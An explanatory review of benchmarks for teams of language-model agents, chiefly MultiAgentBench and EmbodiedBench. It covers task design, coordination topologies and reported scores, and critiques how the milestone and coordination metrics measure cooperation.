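# Benchmarks for multi-agent language-model systems: MultiAgentBench, EmbodiedBench and the measurement of cooperation

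## What a benchmark for a team of language-model agents contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. The familiar benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, consist of questions whose answers are graded. Benchmarks for agents are more elaborate. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it receives an observation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), divides each pass through the loop into retrieving relevant memories, reasoning, planning, acting through a tool, and storing what happened. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in the same environment or on the same task, whether or not they can send each other messages.

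People build multi-agent systems in the hope that a team can do what a single agent cannot, or at least finish sooner. Whether the agents cooperate is a separate question. Cooperation means that agents adjust their actions to one another to reach a shared goal. Exchanging many messages doesn't guarantee this, and agents that watch each other's actions can do it well without any messages.

*MultiAgentBench* and *EmbodiedBench* represent the two main approaches. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives teams of agents mostly written tasks, such as drafting a research proposal or diagnosing a faulty database. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a single agent in simulated homes, or in control of a simulated robot arm, and has it act on what it sees in images. Because it tests only one agent, EmbodiedBench can measure abilities that a team member would need, but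 not cooperation. The literature does not always make this distinction. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists EmbodiedBench next to MultiAgentBench among evaluations of multi-agent systems.

### One round of a household task

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains household chores for teams of two to four agents. In one chore, the agents are told to put a key chain, a watch, a credit card and a remote control in a box, then close the box. The chore takes place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms whose objects an agent can pick up, open, slice or switch on. In this example, the team has two agents, each run with a separate call to the model.

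Suppose three of the items are already in the box. Agent 1 stands beside it with empty hands, and agent 2 has just arrived holding the remote control. A new round begins, and each agent receives an image of the room from its own viewpoint. The accompanying text gives the goal, a list of which parts of it are currently true, teammates' messages from earlier rounds, the results of the agent's recent actions, and what it is holding. Below that is a numbered menu of actions. The model replies in three lines: a short reason, the number of one action, and a one-sentence note to the team. A program turns the chosen number into a command for the simulator.

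Both agents choose their actions based on the same snapshot of the room. Neither sees the other's choice, and their notes arrive only in the next round. Agent 2 chooses to put the remote control in the box. If agent 1 chooses to wait, the remote control goes in, and either agent can close the box a round later. If agent 1 chooses to close the box and the simulator carries out that action first, agent 2's action fails because the box is shut. The simulator then reports a success to agent 1 and a failure to agent 2, and the next round starts with the box closed.

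The simulator sends the list of goal progress to every agent. Agent 1 could therefore learn that the remote control was missing without reading agent 2's messages, and a team could get the order right without any messages. Details like this, which are easy to miss in a paper's appendix, determine how much the agents need to cooperate.

The episode ends when the team finishes or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take. Chen and colleagues then record whether the team succeeded and compute a construct score from the log of actions. The team succeeds if all four items are in the closed box at the end. The construct score measures one kind of coordination on a scale from 0 to 1, and in this chore it falls each time the team violates the required order. A team that closed the box too early, reopened it, added the remote control and closed it again would count as fully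 successful but lose points on the construct score.

### Five design choices

A benchmark for a team of language-model agents specifies the task, what the agents see, what they may do, how they communicate, and how to score them.

Tasks range from chores to office work. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) has 100,000 household instructions across 60 simulated houses. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 96 chores, such as laying a dinner table, each with two to seven subgoals. Much of MultiAgentBench consists of reasoning-centric tasks, which agents do mainly by thinking and writing, with no physical state to manage. It also includes a bargaining game and the party game Werewolf, where the agents' goals conflict, so it partly measures competition.

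Agents can observe their environment through images or text. In MECoBench, each agent receives four small images per step, showing the views to its front, back, left and right. Many other benchmarks are text-only, with a program that describes the environment in words. Whether all the agents see the same thing matters just as much. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a cooking game for two agents, shows both agents the state of the whole kitchen at every step. They therefore don't need to tell each other about the kitchen, but they still need to discuss the recipe, which only one of them knows.

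EmbodiedBench, by Yang and colleagues, draws the usual distinction between low-level and high-level actions. A low-level action is a single movement that a robot could execute directly. For the benchmark's robot arm, it is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation and one for whether the gripper is open. A high-level action, such as "find a hand towel", stands for a sequence of turning, scanning and walking. Team benchmarks mostly use high-level actions. The simulator then handles the movements, so a failure is more likely to come from bad planning than from poor motor control. In MultiAgentBench, an action is a function call, for instance to a search engine or a code editor.

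The coordination topology is the pattern of who may talk to or direct whom. In a star, one planner directs everybody; in a tree, planners direct other planners; in a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next; in a graph, connected agents talk directly. The timing of communication gets less discussion and probably should get more. Liu and colleagues let agents exchange messages before each action, so a warning about the box would arrive in time to change what agent 1 does. In CoCoBench, the same warning comes a round late. Talking uses no steps in either benchmark. For COOP², Yang and colleagues limit both clock time and the number of steps, so a team that talks for longer has less time to act.

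Scores divide into outcome metrics and process metrics. An outcome metric depends only on the final result; success rate is the standard example. A process metric depends on what the agents did or said along the way. Chen and colleagues use recorded actions, Sun and colleagues compare each agent's actions with reference sequences that complete the dish, and Zhu and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that grades the agents' plans and messages. Process metrics are useful because, as Yang and colleagues argue in COOP², a team can succeed through the efforts of one member or fail after cooperating reasonably well, and the final result doesn't show that this happened.

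Some scores don't fall clearly on one side. PARTNR includes instructions like "remove the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates", and the final state of the table doesn't show the order in which this happened. Chang and colleagues therefore compute success from the complete sequence of simulator states. This score measures what happened in the house and when, but not how well the partners divided the work.

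### One decision-maker and several

Researchers often describe an agent's situation with a piece of mathematics called a partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that Yang and colleagues use for EmbodiedBench, the world at time $t$ is in some state $s_t$, which covers the position and condition of every object. The agent never sees $s_t$. It sees an image $I_t$, which leaves out whatever is behind it or inside a closed fridge. It chooses an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action (this is the "Markov" part). One image is rarely enough to go on, so the agent keeps a history of its actions and images,

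$$h_t = (a_0, I_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, I_t).$$

The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid L, h_t)$, gives the probability of each action given the instruction $L$ and the history $h_t$. The reward is 1 when the state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximize the probability of a final reward of 1.

For a team, Chen and colleagues give each agent $i$ its own observation $o_t^i$ of the shared state and collect all the agents' choices into a joint action $(u_t^1, \ldots, u_t^N)$. The next state depends on all of these choices, so the changes agent 1 sees depend partly on what other agents have observed and done. Chen and colleagues call a task coordination-coupled when one agent's action alters whether another agent's action is possible, useful or efficient. For example, closing the box is coupled to filling it. Without any coupling, a team task is equivalent to several solo tasks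 in the same house.

The formula does not specify who chooses the actions. In CoCoBench's centralised mode, a single model receives all the agents' images side by side and picks the next action for one body at a time. By the definition given above, that is one agent with several bodies, and it has no other agent to adjust to. This mode tests planning for a team, which is useful to measure but is not cooperation. Liu and colleagues use "centralised" differently, for an arrangement in which workers report to a leader that assigns jobs, but each worker still chooses its own action. Those agents are separate, so a worker can misreport or misunderstand.

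### When a task needs more than one agent

One agent could do the whole box chore if the step budget allowed it, because the two menus offer the same kinds of action. Agent 1 could fetch all four items while agent 2 stands idle. The task allows cooperation, since two agents can fetch items at the same time, but does not require it. This distinction is less clear when the step budget is set for two agents, because an agent working alone may then run out of steps on a chore it could otherwise finish.

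Sun and colleagues argue that many supposedly collaborative benchmarks consist of tasks one agent could complete alone, so the results don't show how much collaboration contributed. In their kitchen benchmark, each of two agents can reach equipment that the other cannot, they have to pass ingredients across a shared counter, and only one has the recipe, so neither can make the dish alone.

There are other ways to make cooperation necessary. Liu and colleagues run each of their 96 chores in two versions. In the parallel version, every agent may enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent must stay in its own part of the home, so agents have to pass along any object that belongs in another part. The chore stays the same, but cooperation goes from optional to necessary. COOP² includes a gathering game, adapted from a simplified Minecraft, in which one agent can collect wood or stone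 alone, but coal needs two agents and iron and diamond need three, all close by and collecting at the same moment. In PARTNR, some chores involve an action, such as washing dishes, that one of the two partners cannot perform. Other chores have no constraints, so either partner can do any part.

These differences affect what a good score can show. If one agent could do the whole task, a team's success can be evidence of cooperation only when compared with a solo baseline, the result of one agent doing the task alone. If the task requires several agents, success shows that several contributed, but not necessarily that they cooperated. Three agents that each head for the nearest iron for their own reasons could meet the rule by luck, without taking account of one another. Luck is a less likely explanation when an object has to change hands in a particular place, or when the agents have to succeed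 many times. Failure is ambiguous in every case, because an agent may have been unable to do its own share.

### Three meanings of "embodied"

Papers use the word "embodied" for agents that act through a body in a simulated or real space. The word can mean that the agents receive images, that a simulator executes their actions (so an action may fail, and a written plan alone does not count as success), or that the agents face constraints of space, time and shared objects. These three features do not always occur together.

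MECoBench combines images, executed actions and physical limits. Its agents see images and act in a simulated apartment, where each can hold at most two objects and cannot open a container with both hands full. If two agents grab the same object at once, the simulator randomly gives it to one of them, and the other stays idle for that step. Agents must be within two metres of each other to hand over an object. COOP²'s experiments use written descriptions of a two-dimensional grid instead of images, but they still impose physical limits, since three agents must line up and push together to move a block of weight three. EmbodiedBench has images, executed actions and physical limits, but only one agent. In MultiAgentBench, the closest thing to embodiment is a set of Minecraft building tasks, where agents change a shared world through function calls.

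Constraints matter more for cooperation than images do, because they make one agent's actions depend on another's. Images make each agent's own job harder, but they give it a reason to consult a teammate mainly when the teammate can see something it cannot. A crude grid with blocks too heavy for one agent to move can therefore require more cooperation than a lifelike environment.

| Benchmark | Team size | Text or images | Action level | Type of score |
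|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgentBench, Zhu and colleagues | Teams; five agents in the database task, one to seven tried in research | Text | Function calls | Outcome: task score. Process: milestones, and a coordination score from a judge model |
| EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues | One agent | Images | High and low | Outcome: success |
| PARTNR, Chang and colleagues | Two | Text | High and low | Success and percentage complete, from the sequence of simulator states |
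| Collab-Overcooked, Sun and colleagues | Two | Text | High | Outcome: success. Process: match with reference action sequences |
| COOP², Yang and colleagues | Three or six | Text | High | Outcome: value of completed tasks. Process: violated constraints |
| MECoBench, Liu and colleagues | One to five | Images | High | Outcome: success and subgoals completed. Process: division of labour, conflicts, failed handovers |
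| CoCoBench, Chen and colleagues | Two to four | Images | High | Outcome: success. Process: construct score from recorded actions |

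## MultiAgentBench: tasks, team structures and results

MultiAgentBench consists of six scenarios and MARBLE, the program that runs teams of agents through them. In four scenarios, the agents share a goal, which is to write a research proposal, build a structure in Minecraft, diagnose a slow database or develop software. The other two, Werewolf and bargaining, are competitive. Zhu and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already covered both cooperation and competition in *BattleAgentBench* (2024), arguing that existing tests graded collaboration too coarsely and ignored settings where agents both collaborate and compete.

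### From task file to finished run

The database scenario is a convenient example of how MARBLE works. A task file states the problem, describes each agent's role and expertise, and lists the relations between agents. From this, MARBLE builds a graph

$$G = (\mathcal{A}, E),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents and each member of $E$ is a triple $(a_i, r, a_j)$, such as $(a_1, \text{collaborates}, a_2)$. The relation $r$ can also be "supervises" or "negotiates". Two agents can exchange messages only if a triple connects them, so whoever writes the task file decides who can talk to whom.

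MARBLE has two kinds of role, planners that divide up the work and actors that do it. In the database scenario, the planner gives each of five actors one possible cause of the slowdown to investigate. An actor picks a function call, such as a database query, and MARBLE runs it and returns the result as text.

MARBLE stores the results in two kinds of memory. Shared memory holds common knowledge and the team's decisions, while each agent's individual memory holds its own experiences and observations. Individual memory has a short-term part, which drops the oldest entries when it fills up, and a long-term part, from which MARBLE retrieves relevant entries for the agent's next prompt. Like the list of goal progress in CoCoBench's box chore, shared memory lets an agent see what its teammates have done without exchanging messages.

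The cycle repeats for at most five rounds in research tasks and 20 in Minecraft. A language model records the milestones the team reaches, and a fixed rule or a judge model grades the final result.

### Four tasks with a shared goal

In the research scenario, the agents receive the introduction of a published machine-learning paper and must propose a new research idea. A program writes each agent's profile from the past publications of one of the paper's authors. The agents' tools search for papers by keyword, title or topic, list an author's collaborators and fetch web pages. The proposal must answer five questions: what the problem is, why it matters, why it is hard, why nobody has solved it yet, and what the method and expected results are. A judge model then rates the proposal for innovation, safety and feasibility. One agent could do this alone, since the tools are ordinary searches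 and the proposal is about a page of text.

The agents in the Minecraft task never see the game's three-dimensional world. They receive a written list with the type, position and orientation of every block in the target structure, and they act through 11 functions, such as `navigateTo` and `placeBlock`, which a program called Mineflayer carries out in the game. Zhu and colleagues removed hostile creatures, put all the necessary blocks in a chest near the starting point and limited how far the agents could wander. The task score is the percentage of blocks that end up with the right type, position and orientation. Agents can hand blocks to each other, but a single agent can place any block, so one agent could build the whole structure given enough rounds.

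The database scenario runs a real PostgreSQL database with one of five faults hidden among ordinary queries: very large reads, very large writes, many queries competing for the same locks, unnecessary indexes, or too many clean-up operations. The agents can query the database's own statistics and know which tables are relevant to each fault, but they have to write the queries themselves. The symptoms overlap. For example, a lot of data must be written before a lot can be read. The team may therefore name two causes, and it gets full credit if one is right. Five agents can investigate the five causes in parallel, but one agent could also check them one by one.

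The coding scenario gives the agents a specification for a small program, such as a game or an educational tool. The agents can call functions to write, run, debug, revise, test and review code. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to adapt the specifications from an existing dataset so that each involved some coordination. For example, a team may have to design a data model before it can build the features that use it. But a single programmer routinely handles such dependencies between steps by doing the steps in order.

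The agents' specialized roles don't change this much. One model plays every member of the team, so a "debugger" and a "tester" have different profiles but the same training. A profile may direct an agent to a useful part of the work, but it gives the agent little knowledge that its teammates lack. The main results don't include a single-agent baseline, so high task scores in these four scenarios are weak evidence of cooperation. Zhu and colleagues varied the team size, starting from one agent, but only in the research scenario.

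### Two games with opposing sides

In the bargaining scenario, two buyers and two sellers negotiate over a product from an Amazon listing, with prices from \$5.80 to \$149.99. Each agent receives a personality, a negotiating style and priorities such as fast delivery or clearing stock. It can make an offer, accept one, reject one with a counteroffer, share information, ask about the other side's intentions or walk away. A judge model rates the strategies, the progress towards a deal and the quality of the interaction. An agent needs a counterparty to negotiate with, but not a teammate. Both sides have an interest in reaching some agreement, but a better price for one is a worse price for the other.

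Werewolf comes closest to requiring cooperation. The werewolves know each other and attack one player each night. The villagers don't know who the werewolves are, and everyone votes each day on whom to expel. Some villagers have special powers: the seer learns one player's identity each night, the guard can protect a player, and the witch has one antidote and one poison. The players also elect a sheriff, whose vote counts as one and a half votes. A seer who finds a werewolf gains little unless other villagers believe the seer and vote the same way.

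Zhu and colleagues score only the villagers, on the grounds that werewolves can often win without much teamwork. GPT-4o plays the werewolves in every game, so all villager teams face the same opponent. To create starting points, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o agents play both sides and saved 100 game states. They use these in two ways:

- In single-day runs, the model under test takes over the villagers at a saved point and plays one night and one day. It earns a point if the seer survives, two for voting out a werewolf, and two for a successful use of the antidote or the poison. The result is a percentage of the maximum.
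- In full-game runs, it takes over after the first night and plays to the end. The result is the percentage of games that the villagers win.

The task score averages these two percentages, which can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini scored 14.1 by earning 25% of the available points in single days and winning 3% of full games. In single-day runs, a team also inherits the speeches and votes of the GPT-4o villagers it replaces and may face distrust that another model caused, so full games test its own coordination more directly.

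### Topologies and planning methods

MARBLE can run the same task with different coordination topologies. Zhu and colleagues compared the star, tree, chain and graph in the research scenario. The graph had the best task score and used tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) most efficiently. The star had a similar task score. The tree, with its layers of planners, had the lowest task and coordination scores and used many tokens.

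This result is plausible for proposal writing, where every participant can usefully comment on every part and layers of management mainly add delay. It doesn't show that the graph is best in general, since a chain ought to suit work that must happen in a fixed order. Some evidence from coding also favours the graph, however. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) ran three-agent coding teams 100 times in each of two topologies. Teams of GPT-4o-mini scored 51.2 in a graph and 45.8 in a tree. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the scores were 57.4 and 45.8.

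In a star, much depends on the planner, and Zhu and colleagues tested four ways for it to plan. With a plain prompt, the model writes a plan directly. With chain of thought, it receives the agents' profiles and summaries of earlier subtasks, then reasons step by step before assigning work. In group discussion, several agents contribute to the plan. In self-evolving planning, the planner records the expected result of each task, compares it with the actual result in the next round, and keeps the lessons for later plans.

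Self-evolving planning had the best coordination score in the research scenario, and its task score was close to that of chain of thought, which had the highest. According to Zhu and colleagues, it also raised the rate at which teams reached milestones by 3%. This is one of the paper's headline results, but it's unclear from the abstract whether it means 3 percentage points or a relative increase of 3%. The gain is small enough that it would take many runs to rule out chance.

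Group discussion did worst on every measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the planning group was too large, and compare it to a large organisation. Another possible explanation is that the participants were copies of one model and had little new information to exchange. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another experiment varied the maximum number of rounds in Minecraft, using GPT-4o-mini. Task and coordination scores both rose as the limit went from one round to seven, then fell sharply at ten. At 20 rounds the task score recovered, but the coordination score was no higher than at seven. Zhu and colleagues suspect that long runs produce conflicting instructions and too much communication. But conflicting instructions would not obviously explain why the task score recovered at 20 rounds, and with only ten building tasks, the dip could be random variation between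 runs.

### The 2025 scores

The main experiment compared five models from 2023 and 2024, all in the graph topology. The table gives their task scores out of 100, from the March 2025 preprint.

| Model | Research | Minecraft | Database | Coding | Bargaining | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 59.9 | 72.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 0.2 | 53.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 19.8 |
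| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.0 | 9.2 | 28.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.2 | 5.1 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 14.1 |

The preprint's abstract reports that GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score and that the graph was the best topology for research. The ACL version's abstract omits both claims but keeps the 3% gain from self-evolving planning.

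GPT-4o-mini's lead depends on the Minecraft scenario. It averages 52.7 over all six scenarios, against 48.0 for Llama-3.1-70B, but without Minecraft Llama-3.1-70B leads by 57.6 to 56.6. Llama-3.1-70B scored near zero in Minecraft because fewer than half of the function calls it wrote would run, so its agents couldn't reliably place blocks however well they coordinated. About 80% of calls ran for the other two Llama models, and almost 100% for the two GPT models.

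The database scores look worse when compared with random guessing. A team that named two of the five faults at random would be right 40% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B scored below this, and the best model scored only 13 points above it. In bargaining, all five models scored within three points of each other, so the scenario hardly distinguishes between them.

In Werewolf, the models differ most clearly in their results from full games. Llama-3.3-70B won 35% of its games as the villagers, while the other four models won between 1% and 9%. Zhu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the villagers, and it won 25%. With roughly 100 games per model, chance could explain the gap between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, but not the larger gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the other four.

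### Newer models on the same tasks

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran four of the scenarios with models from 2025 and two of the original five models. UniACE is a common program for running many benchmarks. It keeps each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaces the surrounding software, in this case MARBLE's prompts, orchestration and function-call format. Gemini 3 Flash is the judge for tasks that need one.

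| Model and program | Research | Database | Coding | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MARBLE | 80.8 | 53.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, UniACE | 33.3 | 57.0 | 52.1 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MARBLE | 84.1 | 45.0 | 65.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, UniACE | 68.3 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, UniACE | 89.7 | 80.7 | 46.4 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, UniACE | 88.0 | 99.3 | 50.7 | 79.4 |
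| Qwen3-235B, UniACE | 85.0 | 84.0 | 28.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, UniACE | 81.2 | 88.7 | 33.5 | 79.0 |

Changing only the program lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 47 points in research and 34 in bargaining. Research scores also depended on the source of the papers. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6 when it searched the live web and 68.3 when it used saved copies of the relevant pages. UniACE scores are therefore not comparable with the older MARBLE scores, and progress can be judged only by comparing rows that share a program.

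Within UniACE, newer models score much higher on the database task. GPT-5-mini found the fault in 99.3% of cases, which leaves almost no room for a better team to improve. Research and bargaining scores mostly rose as well, but coding scores did not, and Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, outscored all four newer ones. It's unlikely to be the better programmer, so the coding score probably depends heavily on something else, such as how well a model's output fits the program and the judge's expectations. Because UniACE replaces MARBLE's orchestration, its results show how newer models handle the tasks, not how well they would work in MARBLE's team structures.

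Abdurahman and colleagues used the MultiAgentBench framework with small models and a task measure that also includes progress on milestones. Their unmodified GPT-4o-mini teams scored 69.8 in research, 57.2 in bargaining and 25.3 in Werewolf. Zhu, Du and colleagues reported 84.1, 74.5 and 14.1 for the same model. The milestone component may account for part of the difference, but gaps of 11 to 17 points are larger than most of the differences between models in the original table.

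*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) draws some of its roughly 400 tasks from MultiAgentBench and assigns them to groups of 8 to 512 agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. The developers of MASEval, a software library for evaluating multi-agent systems, maintain a version of the benchmark with bug fixes. They warn in their documentation that they have not checked its results against the original or tested Minecraft. Minecraft, the only scenario with a physical state to manage, has had the least follow-up, since neither UniACE nor Abdurahman and colleagues' study covers it either.

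### "Emergent" behaviour in the transcripts

Zhu, Du and colleagues also report "aha-moments", in which agents show social behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. They describe agents that share information selectively, split into camps according to whom they trust, and change strategy as a game develops. The evidence comes from a handful of transcripts, mostly from Werewolf.

In the most impressive game, the villagers, played by Llama-3.3-70B, lose the player with the guard role on the first night. The witch, James, reveals his role and wins the election for sheriff. The seer, Janet, announces her own role and confirms that James is not a werewolf. When the werewolves kill James, he passes the sheriff's badge to Janet, who exposes a second werewolf and later passes the badge to Robert, the last villager. In the final vote between Robert and the last werewolf, Robert's extra half vote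 as sheriff wins the game for the villagers.

This fits the definition of cooperation well, because the villagers use each other's information, and James's choice of successor makes sense only because of what Janet has told the group. One game shows that these agents can cooperate, but not how often they do so or whether cooperation explains why this model wins more games than the others. With the same model, the villagers lost about two thirds of their full games. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour is new, since the models may have learned it from the many existing texts on Werewolf strategy.

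A transcript can also support more than one explanation. In another game, a GPT-4o seer identifies a werewolf on the first night but tells nobody, for fear of becoming a target. The werewolves attack the seer, and the witch decides not to use the antidote. Zhu, Du and colleagues attribute the defeat to a lack of trust between the seer and the witch. But the witch's recorded reasoning repeatedly mentions a lack of information about the victim. A witch who trusted everyone might have made the same choice, because the seer had never revealed their role.

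In other transcripts, agents talk without cooperating. In one Minecraft run, two agents repeatedly offer, in nearly identical words, to help each other design supporting blocks. Neither suggests a design, so the messages contain nothing that either agent could use to adjust its actions.

Counting behaviour over many games gives stronger evidence than selected examples. Abdurahman and colleagues had agents rate the other players from 1 to 7 on eight traits, including trustworthiness and maliciousness, and add the ratings to their own prompts. In Werewolf, agents rated villagers 0.75 points more trustworthy than werewolves on average. Players with higher maliciousness ratings were also more likely to lose the next vote, which suggests that agents acted on their judgements of one another. The quality of these judgements seems to matter. GPT-4o-mini's task score rose from 25.3 to 36.5 with ratings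 from Qwen3-8B. With its own ratings, the score rose only to 29.5, which was not a statistically significant increase.

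## How MultiAgentBench scores teamwork, and what final results hide

MultiAgentBench gives every run a task score for its final result. Zhu and colleagues added two process metrics, a milestone indicator and a coordination score, to measure how well the agents worked together. Both metrics rely on a language model's judgements, and the published numbers are harder to interpret than they look.

### Two blind spots

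In COOP², Yang and colleagues describe two things that final results can hide, success through one member's effort and failure despite some real cooperation. Both could occur in MultiAgentBench's database scenario. One actor might find the fault while the other four run useless queries, and the team would get full credit. But if all five pooled their evidence, correctly ruled out two causes and then named the wrong two of the remaining three, they would score zero, the same as a team that guessed wrong without looking at the database.

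*AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, shows how much a success rate can leave out. Gemini 3 Flash fully completed 52.0% of the tasks, but its partial success rate was 71.5%, so many failed runs contained useful work. That doesn't prove the agents cooperated in those runs, since one agent can finish half a task alone. In successful runs, less than a third of agents' actions contributed to the success, even for the best model, according to the benchmark's own causal measure.

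A team's gain can also come from extra computation rather than coordination. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, warns of this because any system with enough compute can raise its task success. Five agents make more model calls than one, and a single agent with the same number of calls might have improved just as much. In the blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) similarly complains that the score on HumanEval, a popular coding test, leaves out how many tokens a team used, how many turns were redundant and what happened when an agent got stuck.

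### The case for outcome metrics

Outcome metrics remain popular because they are easy to compute, other researchers can check them, and they allow comparisons between very different systems. A short program can score a database diagnosis or a Minecraft building. Nobody has to decide what good teamwork looks like, and a team can't raise its score by sounding cooperative. The final result is also what users usually care about.

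Grading the path to a result takes far more work than grading the result itself. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a judge model must identify each step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress, in runs that can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models in customer transactions, notes that comparing the final database with the correct one doesn't rely on a judge that may miss errors, but can't show where an agent's behaviour went wrong.

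These advantages depend on a result that a program can check. MultiAgentBench clearly has one in the database, Minecraft and Werewolf scenarios, but in research and bargaining a judge model grades the outcome. It is less clear how coding is scored. Zhu and colleagues list it among the scenarios with rule-based scores, but their appendix describes five-point ratings with bonus points for innovative solutions, which a simple rule could hardly award. So up to half of the benchmark's task scores come from a model's judgment.

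Outcome scores are also comparable only when the tasks and criteria match. ChatDev and MetaGPT are both multi-agent systems for writing software. According to Meiklejohn's post, ChatDev's paper reports that 88% of programs could be executed and MetaGPT's reports 41%, but the two papers used different benchmarks and criteria, so the figures don't show which system is better.

### The milestone indicator

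MultiAgentBench records milestones as a first attempt to measure what happens during a run. In the research scenario, a team reaches a milestone by producing a proposal that answers all five questions or by significantly improving an earlier one. After each round, a language model receives the task, summaries of the current and previous rounds, and the current results. It decides whether the team reached a milestone and lists the agents that contributed.

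Suppose there are $N$ agents and $M$ milestones, and agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of them. The agent's own indicator is $n_j/M$. Zhu and colleagues average this over the team to get the overall figure, which they call a key performance indicator (KPI):

$$\mathrm{KPI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{n_j}{M} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

A team can make more progress than a single agent and still get a lower score on this measure. One agent that completes 8 of 10 milestones scores 8/10 = 0.8. Four agents that complete all 10, with one contributor credited for each, score 10/(4 × 10) = 0.25, less than a third of the single agent's score.

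The reason becomes clear if the credits are added up by milestone instead of by agent. Let $R$ be the number of milestones the team reached and $c$ the average number of agents credited for each. The total number of credits is then $Rc$, so

$$\mathrm{KPI} = \frac{R}{M} \times \frac{c}{N}.$$

The fraction $R/M$ is the team's progress, and $c/N$ is the share of the team that worked on a typical milestone. A team gets a perfect score only if every agent contributes to every milestone. If it assigns each milestone to only one agent, it can't score above $1/N$.

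The formula therefore penalises division of labour, which is one of the main reasons to use a team. In the database scenario, the planner is supposed to give each actor a different cause to investigate. If the actors followed this plan perfectly and each investigation counted as one milestone, the team would score 0.2.

The average also leaves the first blind spot in place. If one member of the four-agent team completes all ten milestones while the others do nothing, the indicator is 0.25, the same as when the four agents share the milestones fairly evenly. The individual values would differ, at 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the first team and, for example, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for the second. It would be more useful to report $R/M$ for progress and the individual values separately for the distribution of work.

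### Does performance fall as teams grow?

The problem matters most for an experiment on team size. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 research tasks, based on papers with at least seven main authors, to teams of 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents. The milestone indicator fell as the team grew. They interpret this as the expected trade-off between more complex collaboration and performance.

At least part of the fall may be arithmetic. The instructions to the model that records research milestones tell it to credit only the top two or three contributors when several agents helped. This puts a ceiling on the indicator, which drops as $N$ grows. The table gives the score of a team that reaches every milestone:

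| Agents in the team | One agent credited per milestone | Two credited | Three credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

A flawless seven-agent team can score at most 0.43, while a flawless single agent scores 1. So the indicator could fall even if larger teams made just as much progress. Without the values of $R$ and $c$ for each team size, we can't tell how much of the reported fall reflects worse performance. The task score rose gradually over the same experiment, which suggests that not much of the fall does.

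The meaning of $M$ is also unclear here. The model identifies research milestones during the run, and a team can in principle keep improving its proposal until the rounds run out. If $M$ counts only the milestones the team reached, $R/M$ is always 1 and does not measure progress.

The coordination score, by contrast, was much higher with three agents than with one. This may also be an artefact. The score averages a grade for communication and a grade for planning, both out of five, and the communication grade is zero if no communication occurs. An agent working alone has nobody to talk to, so it may get zero for communication. Its coordination score then couldn't exceed 2.5 out of five, however good its plan was.

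None of this means that large teams have no real costs. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must combine information that is spread among them, measures the cost in a way that avoids the averaging problem. It compares the success rate of a team of $k$ agents with that of one agent that receives all the information:

$$\text{relative coordination cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate with } k \text{ agents}}{\text{success rate with one agent}}.$$

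If a single agent solved 80% of the tasks and a team solved 60%, the relative drop would be 0.25. Success is measured for the whole team and isn't divided by the number of members. Every model tested did worse as agents were added, so the decline is real in tasks of this kind. Writing a research proposal is different, because each agent can search for whatever it needs.

### The coordination score

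The judge model grades communication using the task, the agents' profiles and relationships, their results and a record of their messages. The grade depends on whether the agents used results to make decisions, wrote clear messages and respected their relationships and profiles, and whether the communication helped the task along. The model grades planning using the profiles and a record of the plans. That grade depends on the clarity of the assignments and roles, the distribution of work, and whether the planning led to progress. Both grades run from 1 (very poor) to 5 (exceptional). Zhu and colleagues average the two and multiply by 20, so a team that communicates scores at least 20 out of 100.

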